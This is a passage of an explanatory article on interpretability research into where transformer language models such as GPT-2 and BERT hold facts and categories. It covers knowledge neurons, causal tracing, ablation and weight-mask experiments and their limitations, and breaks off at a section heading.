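# Where transformer language models keep factual and categorical knowledge, and what masking experiments can show

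## The claim and the parts of a transformer it names

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After training on enough text, a model will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "A message is a type of" with "communication". It has no separate database of facts, so the numbers that make up the network, called weights or parameters, must somehow carry those connections. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use.

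Researchers disagree about how factual and categorical knowledge is spread over a model's weights. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) put forward the strong hypothesis that each piece of relational knowledge a model expresses is encoded in a limited subset of its parameters. Other versions of the claim name a type of component, usually the attention projections or the feed-forward layers. Interpreting any of these claims requires knowing what the components do, how big they are, and what it means for knowledge to be "in" one of them.

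### Inside a transformer block

Almost all current language models are transformers. In a decoder-only transformer, each position can use only itself and earlier text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes this as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

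Experiments on individual weights need a model whose weights are public. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common choice. It is tiny by present standards but has all the parts that matter here.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its token embedding matrix holds a row of 768 numbers for each. A second table holds a row for each of the 1,024 possible positions in the text. For each token in the prompt, the model adds the token's row to the position's row. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network in these terms. The stream does no processing itself but passes through a stack of twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a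 feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that both kinds of layer take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. A later layer can therefore cancel an earlier layer's output only by adding the negative of that output.

Attention moves information between token positions. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, three matrices turn the vector $x$ at each position into a query, a key and a value:

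$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The layer compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. A function called softmax converts the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the layer uses those shares to average the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

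Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. GPT-2 small runs twelve such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions a head draws on. Separately, $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. For example, at the last word of "The capital of France is", a head might give most of its attention weight to "France" and copy part of the vector at that position.

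The feed-forward layer works on each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}$$

In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, the function $g$ suppresses most negative values, and $W_{\text{out}}$ reduces the result to 768 numbers. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons. $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are biases, constants that the layer adds whatever its input, and GPT-2's attention projections have them too. Before each layer, a normalisation step called LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a trained gain and adds a trained bias.

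After the last block and a final normalisation, the output head multiplies the vector by a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 reuses its token embedding matrix in the output head, which is called tied embeddings.

Every layer only adds to the stream, so the score of a candidate word is a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it as one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer, and one for the original embedding. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding term, which bypasses the blocks, often helps to represent word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", so even the embeddings can carry something that looks like a fact. The largest term isn't necessarily the source of an answer, because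 what a layer adds depends on what earlier layers have put into the stream.

### GPT-2 small, part by part

Khan (2024), in *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, arrives at 124,439,808 parameters, and the online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives the same total. Separating the biases from the matrices they accompany produces this breakdown:

| Part | Dimensions | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
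| Token and position embeddings | 50,257 × 768 and 1,024 × 768 | 39,383,808 | 31.6% |
| Attention matrices | four of 768 × 768 in each of 12 blocks | 28,311,552 | 22.8% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 768 × 3,072 and 3,072 × 768 in each of 12 blocks | 56,623,104 | 45.5% |
| Biases outside normalisation | 6,912 in each of 12 blocks | 82,944 | 0.07% |
| Normalisation gains and biases | 1,536 in each of 25 steps | 38,400 | 0.03% |
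| Output head | same matrix as the token embeddings | 0 extra | 0% |

Many papers, including the one by Bayazit and colleagues, call this model "117M". According to the README in the *gpt 2* code repository, that figure came from an error in the original parameter counts.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, puts about two-thirds of a model's parameters in the feed-forward layers and a third in attention. For GPT-2 small, that is right for the matrices inside the blocks, but counting the embeddings brings the feed-forward share of the whole model below half. Weights picked at random from the block matrices would include about two feed-forward weights for every attention weight, so finding most of a model's knowledge in feed-forward weights does not show that those layers are special. Parameter count also does not measure influence. Biases and normalisation parameters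 make up a thousandth of the model, yet a single normalisation gain rescales one entry of the vector at every position in the text.

Several of these parts differ in newer models. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave out the biases. Llama 2 also replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads, so its $W_K$ and $W_V$ are smaller than its $W_Q$. Llama's feed-forward layers have a third matrix, which acts as a gate. Some models, such as GPT-NeoX, have a separate matrix for the output head, which would add 38.6 million parameters to GPT-2 small. A finding about GPT-2's "attention weights" therefore concerns a somewhat different set of matrices than the same term covers in a newer model.

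### Single facts and categories

Experimenters usually represent a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) gives the example (France, capital-of, Paris). Categorical knowledge takes the same form with the relation IsA, as in (house, IsA, building). To test a model for this knowledge, experimenters use a template to turn the triplet into a sentence, such as "A house is a building". They then give the model everything before the last word and measure the probability it assigns to that word.

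There are reasons to suspect that a network would hold categories differently from single facts. One is that many words share a category. Bayazit and colleagues drew IsA triplets from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and the larger of their WordNet collections has 9,707 distinct subjects but only 2,709 categories. Another is that a word's category can be predicted from similar words. A model whose training text never included the sentence "A chorizo is a kind of sausage" may still have been trained on text that uses "chorizo" and "salami" in the same contexts, and training will tend to give the two words similar vectors. Whatever computation produces "sausage" from "salami" will then probably work for "chorizo" too. This doesn't work for capitals, because the fact that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help predict the capital of Burkina Faso, so the network needs something particular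 to that country.

If this is right, a category might follow from the general arrangement of word vectors, with no weights dedicated to the individual triplet. Removing one triplet while sparing its neighbours would then be hard, since the neighbours help to produce it. But the line between the two kinds of knowledge is blurry. One factual relation that Elhelo and colleagues test links landmarks to countries. Many landmarks share a country, just as many subjects share a category, and a landmark's name often reveals its country. Some IsA triplets, such as "Evidence is an indication", are close to arbitrary, and a reader would not guess them from similar words. It is reasonable to expect a difference between the two kinds of knowledge, but experiments have to check it.

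### Perplexity, ablation and weight masks

The standard measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability. For $N$ tokens to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* uses the example of a language with only three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". For a single missing word, perplexity is one divided by that word's probability.

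Bayazit and colleagues use perplexity on the missing word as a proxy for the model's confidence in a triplet. GPT-2 small has a perplexity of 96.3 on their sixteen triplets about communication. If this was averaged in the usual way, the right word typically gets a probability of about one in a hundred. Guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,257, so the model has learned a good deal, but saying it "knows" these triplets would overstate its confidence. Perplexity also depends on phrasing. The researchers tried several templates for each triplet and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, so some sentences use "is a" and others "is a type of". A rise in perplexity after an intervention means, most directly, that the model has become less confident about one word in one sentence.

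The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a weight or an activation (a value the network computes while processing a prompt) to zero or some neutral value to see what the model loses. A weight mask does this to many weights at once. It is a list with a zero or a one for each weight it covers, and the experimenter multiplies each weight by its entry. Weights of 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3 under the mask 1, 0, 1 become 0.8, 0 and 0.3. A weight mask is different from an attention mask, which prevents a position from drawing on later text, and from a masked token, which is a blank for the model to fill in. Bayazit and colleagues use weight masks to search for what they call knowledge-critical subnetworks, small sets of weights whose removal suppresses chosen knowledge and little else.

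### What "localised" can mean

Suppose zeroing a few thousand weights makes GPT-2 stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The claim that the fact is localised in those weights could mean any of three things.

- **Storage.** The values of these weights carry the information that the capital is Paris and not Lyon. Had the training text named Lyon, these weights would have come out differently.
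- **Readout.** These weights fetch the information from wherever it is and bring it to the position where the model produces its answer.
- **Place of intervention.** Changing these weights changes the answer, for whatever reason.

An ablation directly shows only that disabling certain weights changes the model's output. Those weights might store the knowledge or help read it out, but either explanation needs its own evidence.

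Elhelo and colleagues look for sets of attention heads and neurons that are necessary, sufficient and specific. A set is *necessary* if removing it destroys the model's performance on the fact. To test whether it is *sufficient*, they replace the subject of the prompt, such as "France", with placeholder tokens and then restore the activations that the set had on the intact prompt. If the right answer returns, the set carried enough information to produce it. (Causal tracing uses the same idea, restoring one activation at a time in a corrupted prompt.) A set is *specific* if neither procedure has much effect on the model's performance elsewhere, which in their experiments means on other facts and on the same fact in a different kind of question.

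A fourth property is *uniqueness*, meaning that no other set would pass the same tests. Elhelo and colleagues do not determine how many sets of parameters encode a given fact. They also caution that a sufficient set may not encode the fact completely, since other parameters may contribute in ways their masks do not capture.

A toy model shows how far apart these properties and storage can be. Let it hold two facts, the capitals of France and Japan. The vector at the country's position is (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan. A single attention weight $c = 1$ copies that vector to the last position, where a feed-forward matrix $M$ converts it into scores for Paris and Tokyo:

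$$\text{scores} = c\,x\,M, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For France the scores are 5 and 0, and softmax gives Paris a probability of 99.3%, a perplexity of about 1.01. Setting $c$ to zero makes both scores zero, which lowers the probability of Paris to 50% and raises the perplexity to 2. The weight $c$ is necessary for the prediction, but it contains no information about capitals. If Tokyo were the capital of France and Paris the capital of Japan, the entries of $M$ would be swapped and $c$ would still be 1.

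Testing for specificity can fail to distinguish a weight that stores a fact from one that only copies it. Zeroing $c$ disrupts the recall of Japan's capital as well as France's, which shows that $c$ is not specific to France. But if each country has its own copying weight, zeroing the French one removes Paris and leaves Tokyo intact. That weight is necessary and specific, even though it stores nothing about which city is the capital.

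Deleting a part that stores a fact can also have little effect. If we add a second copy of $M$ alongside the first, the scores for France become 10 and 0. Deleting either copy leaves scores of 5 and 0, which still give Paris a probability of 99.3%. Each copy stores the fact in full, but an experimenter who deleted them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

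## Evidence that feed-forward layers hold facts

The idea that feed-forward layers hold facts began with a way of rewriting their formula. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, split the layer into its neurons. Let $k_i$ be the column of $W_{\text{in}}$ that feeds neuron $i$, and $v_i$ the row of $W_{\text{out}}$ that carries the neuron's output. Without the biases, the layer is

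$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron looks like an entry in a lookup table. The key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, because $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$. The value $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. For example, a neuron might respond to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value might raise the score of "while" as the next word. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of these key-value pairs across its twelve layers. Attention also has "keys" and "values", but those are different vectors.

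Any number of neurons in a feed-forward layer can be active at once, and the layer adds up their values, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns the one entry that matches. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a version of the formula that includes biases. Each key has a bias that shifts how closely the input must match it, and there is also an output bias that isn't tied to any key.

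### What the keys and values of a trained model do

Any feed-forward layer can be written as keys and values, so the formula alone is not evidence that these layers hold facts. Geva and colleagues therefore examined a model trained on Wikipedia text, with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 passages, and found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of the patterns concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

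To interpret the values, the researchers multiplied each $v_i$ by the output matrix, as if it were the final state of the stream, and took the highest-scoring word. They compared it with the word that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. The upper layers clearly do something like detecting a pattern and promoting a particular word, but this simple account does not hold for the great majority of neurons.

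A single neuron also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the layer promoted most was not the top word of any of its neurons. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of".

The study did not test whether neurons store facts. A neuron that responds to television shows could help with many predictions without storing anything about a particular show. But the results made it reasonable to look for facts among the neurons, and other researchers soon did.

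### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The version they used has the same number of blocks and neurons as GPT-2 small. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they gave BERT "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank:

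$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

$\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on this prompt, and $P$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron is set to a given activation. The method raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps and adds up the resulting changes in probability. Since only one neuron's activation changes, the integral as written equals $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.34 without the neuron, the score is 0.06.

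A high-scoring neuron might relate to grammar or word choice rather than the fact. To filter out such neurons, the researchers repeated the scoring with different phrasings of the same fact, about nine per relation. For each phrasing they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, and then kept only those shared by more than 70% of the phrasings. They adjusted the 70% threshold until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, ending at 4.13. The procedure therefore set the range for this average in advance, though people often cite the work for the claim that a fact is stored in a handful of neurons.

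Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so suppression would take a probability of 0.40 to about 0.28. Suppressing a comparison group of neurons, chosen only for being highly active, lowered the probability by 1.47%. However, the scoring method chooses knowledge neurons because zeroing them lowers this same probability, so some drop was close to guaranteed for them but not for the comparison group.

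Two other results are more informative. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and pairs with different relations shared 0.09. On new sentences collected from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both subject and object, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the subject. For the Irish example, the neurons were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital of Ireland, and much less active on one that calls it an iconic destination. Neurons that store the fact would behave this way, but so would neurons that respond to talk of capitals in general, because the sentences are all about the same country and differ in whether they call Dublin a capital.

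Dai and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a small weight mask. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that turned up most often and set their value vectors to zero, which removes 20 rows from the $W_{\text{out}}$ matrices.

| Relation erased | Its perplexity, before and after | Perplexity of other relations, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
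| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

Perplexity rose more on the erased relation than on the others every time, but two of the large increases are weaker evidence than they look. BERT's perplexity on birthplaces was 1,450 before erasure, which means that it typically gave the right birthplace a probability below one in a thousand, so there was little knowledge to erase. On citizenship, where BERT did best, perplexity rose by only 37%. Work location is the strongest case, but erasing it also did the most damage to other relations, raising their perplexity by about 10%.

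The search covered only feed-forward neurons, so it could not have found facts stored in the attention weights. It also covered only the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer. Neurons there could be helping to read out a fact that is stored elsewhere.

### Grammar has neurons too

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same scoring method to grammar rather than facts. They tested whether determiners agree with nouns in number ("this horse" but "these horses"), using 1,000 sentence pairs that differ only in this agreement. In BERT, the search identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". By the usual measures, grammatical agreement was as localised as facts are, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

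Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Across four sets of agreement sentences, the suppression reversed BERT's preference for the correct form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

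Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "knowledge". They expect knowledge to hold up under rewording and reversal, so a model that completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". A bare association between "capital of Canada" and "Ottawa" would fail that test, but it would still count as storage for the purposes of localisation.

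This result weakens the case for the method more than the case that feed-forward layers store facts. If the search returns two to five neurons for any input, finding such neurons for a fact is little evidence of how the model holds facts. The low rate of reversals is harder to interpret. The neurons may never have been central, or other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss, as the second copy of $M$ does in the toy model.

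### Different neurons for different phrasings

The filtering step in the original method assumes that all phrasings of a fact rely on the same neurons. In *Knowledge Localization* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Chen, Cao and colleagues tested that assumption on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by locating neurons separately for each phrasing. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one phrasing, divided by the number found for at least one. If three phrasings led to ten different neurons, and two of those were found for more than one phrasing, the score would be 0.2.

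They called facts that scored below a threshold inconsistent. With a fixed threshold, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3 were inconsistent under all three methods of locating neurons. These shares depend on the threshold, but the scores are low throughout. With Dai and colleagues' method, even the facts in Llama 3 that counted as consistent had an average score of only 0.16, and the others averaged 0.03.

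Low overlap could simply mean that the methods are noisy. To check, Chen and colleagues erased facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons they had found. The scores below, for inconsistent facts in Llama 3, measure how well the erasure worked on the original question and its rephrasings, and how well it preserved answers to unrelated questions. Higher is better in the first three columns.

| Neurons erased | Original question | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
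|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Those for one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for all phrasings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with consistently high scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons identified from one phrasing of a fact barely changed the model's responses to other phrasings. The neurons therefore affected the response to the prompt used to find them, but this effect was more specific to the prompt than to the fact. Erasing every neuron identified from any phrasing did change the responses to the rephrasings, but it also seriously damaged the model.

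The last row of the table shows their response to critics who would drop the whole idea. Their method favours neurons with high average scores across phrasings and penalises those whose scores vary. This recovered most of the effect on rephrasings with little harm elsewhere. So some neurons do seem to serve a fact across its phrasings, and the older procedures were poor at identifying them.

Chen and colleagues propose that different questions about the same fact involve different neurons, and that attention selects among them. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores on a prompt, the activation of that prompt's knowledge neurons fell, and so did the probability of the answer. Other neurons changed much less. They infer that attention selects knowledge but does not store it. The experiment supports the claim about selection. It can't rule out storage in $W_V$ and $W_O$, the matrices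 that determine what attention copies, because it changed only the attention scores and left those matrices intact.

### Causal tracing, step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method that covers both attention and feed-forward layers at every position in the prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the right answer is "Seattle".

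1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every activation. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. **Restored run.** The experimenter adds the same noise, but at one position and layer puts back the activation from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried enough information to bring it back.

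The difference between the first two runs is the total effect, here 0.922. The difference between the third and the second is the indirect effect of the restored activation:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Repeating the third step for every position and layer shows where the information is as the model runs. The experimenter can restore the whole residual stream at one point, or only what the attention layer or the feed-forward layer added to it.

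Meng and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using 1,000 facts that the model completes correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

| What they restored | Position in the prompt | Gain in probability (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|
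| Residual stream, one layer | Last token of the subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| Feed-forward outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

The figures in the first three rows made the paper influential. At the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"), feed-forward layers had four times the effect of attention layers, with a peak around layer 17, in the middle of the network. Attention had a large effect at the end of the prompt, but in much later layers, around layer 32. This was expected, because the information has to reach the last position for the model to produce the answer. Feed-forward layers therefore have the larger effect at the last subject token, but not in the model as a whole.

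A further experiment tested whether the feed-forward layers were necessary. The researchers restored the residual stream at an early layer but froze the feed-forward outputs at that position in their corrupted state. This removed most of the benefit of the restoration. Restoring a later layer still helped, which suggests that the feed-forward layers had already made their contribution by then. Freezing the attention outputs had no comparable effect.

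From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that identifies the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream. In their account, attention in later layers then copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

The tracing results fit this account, but they could also mean that feed-forward layers help identify the subject rather than recall a fact about it. The noise removes the subject's identity. Restoring an activation that only identified the subject as the Space Needle would also bring "Seattle" back, because later layers could look up the city from there. The model has to assemble "Space", "Need" and "le" into one name at some point, and feed-forward layers may well do that. Tracing can't easily distinguish this from looking up a fact. It also restores activations without changing weights, so it can show where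 information is present but not which weights it came from. Meng and colleagues went on to rewrite weights in one of these layers with a method called ROME, but Hase and colleagues later found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit.

Some facts did not follow the pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title. In two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the overall map looked similar, but attention in the first layers mattered more at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues note that attention parameters may play a larger part in storing facts in those models.

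Niu and colleagues point out that tracing locates facts in the middle layers, while the search for knowledge neurons locates them near the top. The two results come from different positions in the input, which may partly explain the disagreement. Tracing's middle-layer peak was at the subject, while the neuron search covered only the blank where the answer appears. If that explanation is right, the neurons near the top are more likely to read facts out than to store them.

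### How much a trace depends on its settings

Causal tracing requires choosing how to corrupt the prompt. Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and got similar maps, as long as the noise was strong enough. But every version added random numbers to embeddings, producing inputs that the model was never trained on.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted prompts by replacing the subject with another real one, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 pairs of prompts this way and traced GPT-2 XL again. They saw the familiar feed-forward peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it was barely visible when they used real subjects. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

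Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways beyond hiding the subject. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small must complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right name, but under noise they split it almost evenly between the two names. Restoring an earlier group of heads repaired the model's behaviour when the corruption replaced a name with another real name, but only partly when it used noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the results with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, the replacement method gave a sharper peak than noise did.

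The measured effect also depends on how many layers are restored at once. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single feed-forward layer, the effect was usually negligible, so they restored ten at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several layers together with restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. Restoring them together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for groups of three layers, 1.75 times as high for five, and 1.59 times as high for ten.

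A wide window can still be justified, because several layers may do a job together that none of them does alone, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the information builds up across layers. But a trace with a ten-layer window can't localise a fact more precisely than to those ten layers. GPT-2 XL's residual stream is 1,600 numbers wide, so ten of its feed-forward layers contain about 205 million weights, or 13% of the model.

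The results also depend on how researchers measure recovery. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for a specific wrong one, such as "Paris" and "Rome". The choice affects even the finding that the subject's last token is special. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the feed-forward effects at the last subject token added up to 1.74 times those at the subject's middle tokens. With the same corruption but score differences as the measure, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more.

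Niu and colleagues add that the division between an early feed-forward stage and a late attention stage is unstable. It disappeared when they traced grammatical agreement, and many individual facts did not show it. The division still holds on average over 1,000 facts, but it can't be relied on for any one fact.

### Tracing and ablation in newer models

By 2026 researchers had repeated this kind of work on models of seven to eight billion parameters, which are still small but closer to what people now use. The most interesting test involves a masked diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Each position can draw on text to its left and right. In GPT-2, the last token of a name is the first position with access to the whole name, so the peak at that token might be a by-product of processing text from left to right.

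Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared each with a conventional model of similar size. They measured the share of lost probability that restoration recovers, so that models with different levels of confidence could be compared. All four models had the same early site, at the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, where the effect came mainly from the feed-forward layers. They also had a late site in the upper layers, where attention dominated.

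LLaDA is stronger evidence than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, the model it was compared with, and may have inherited the pattern. The peak was weaker and more spread out in both diffusion models than in the models they were compared with, even for facts on which the paired models had similar confidence. Dream and Qwen2.5 also had a smaller contribution from attention in the early layers.

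Park and Jo corrupted the subject with noise and restored several layers at a time, so Zhang and Nanda's objections apply to their traces too. But they also checked the result by disabling feed-forward layers, which needs no noise in the embeddings, and found the same range of layers at the same token. This makes it unlikely that noise alone produced the early site. It is still unclear whether the layers there store the fact or assemble the subject's name.

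In September 2026, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared feed-forward and attention layers by ablation. They wanted a signal that could warn of false statements while a model is writing. To find one, they set the outputs of all feed-forward layers in a consecutive span to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell:

$$\Delta = \log P_{\text{intact}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{answer})$$

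Removing a span of feed-forward layers had the largest effect at layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B, though the peak was less distinct in Qwen. Removing the span had a large effect on names, numbers and answers, but almost no effect on words like "the" and "of". Removing attention layers instead had a smaller effect on factual words, and the difference between factual and function words was also smaller.

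This supports the older view with a method that uses neither noise nor restoration, and it compares the two kinds of layer directly. However, a feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B has about four times as many weights as an attention layer, so removing a span of feed-forward layers takes away far more of the model than removing as many attention layers. Zeroing seven layers at once also puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, which is similar to the concern Zhang and Nanda raise about noise.

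The signal was also high for false statements. In an example from Ryu and colleagues, Llama was asked which country in Northern Europe has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. It answered "Finland" instead of Estonia, and the feed-forward span contributed strongly to the wrong name. Unusually large values of $\Delta$ were more common for false words than for true ones, which made the signal useful as a warning. These layers evidently contribute heavily to producing specific names and numbers, whether or not the model has the fact right, so a large drop after ablation does not by itself show that they store the correct answer.

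## Evidence that attention weights hold facts or categories

Based on causal tracing, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers retrieve a fact and attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. But attention passes information through two weight matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which can also transform it. In a rival account, these matrices also map a subject to one of its attributes, turning "France" into something close to "Paris".

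A small example shows the difference. Let the residual stream have four entries. The first two identify the country, so France is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Japan is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the last two are the scores of Paris and Tokyo. A head reduces this vector to two numbers with $W_V$ and then expands it again with one of two possible output matrices:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O^{\text{copy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O^{\text{lookup}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

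Suppose the last position gives all its attention to "France". With the copying matrix, the head adds (1, 0, 0, 0), and a later layer still has to turn France into Paris. With the lookup matrix, the head adds (0, 0, 5, 0), which raises the score of Paris directly. As in the earlier toy model, swapping the two capitals would change the lookup matrix but not the copying matrix, so only the lookup head stores the fact. But both heads can have the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and blocking attention to "France" would remove the answer with either head.

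### Recall in three steps

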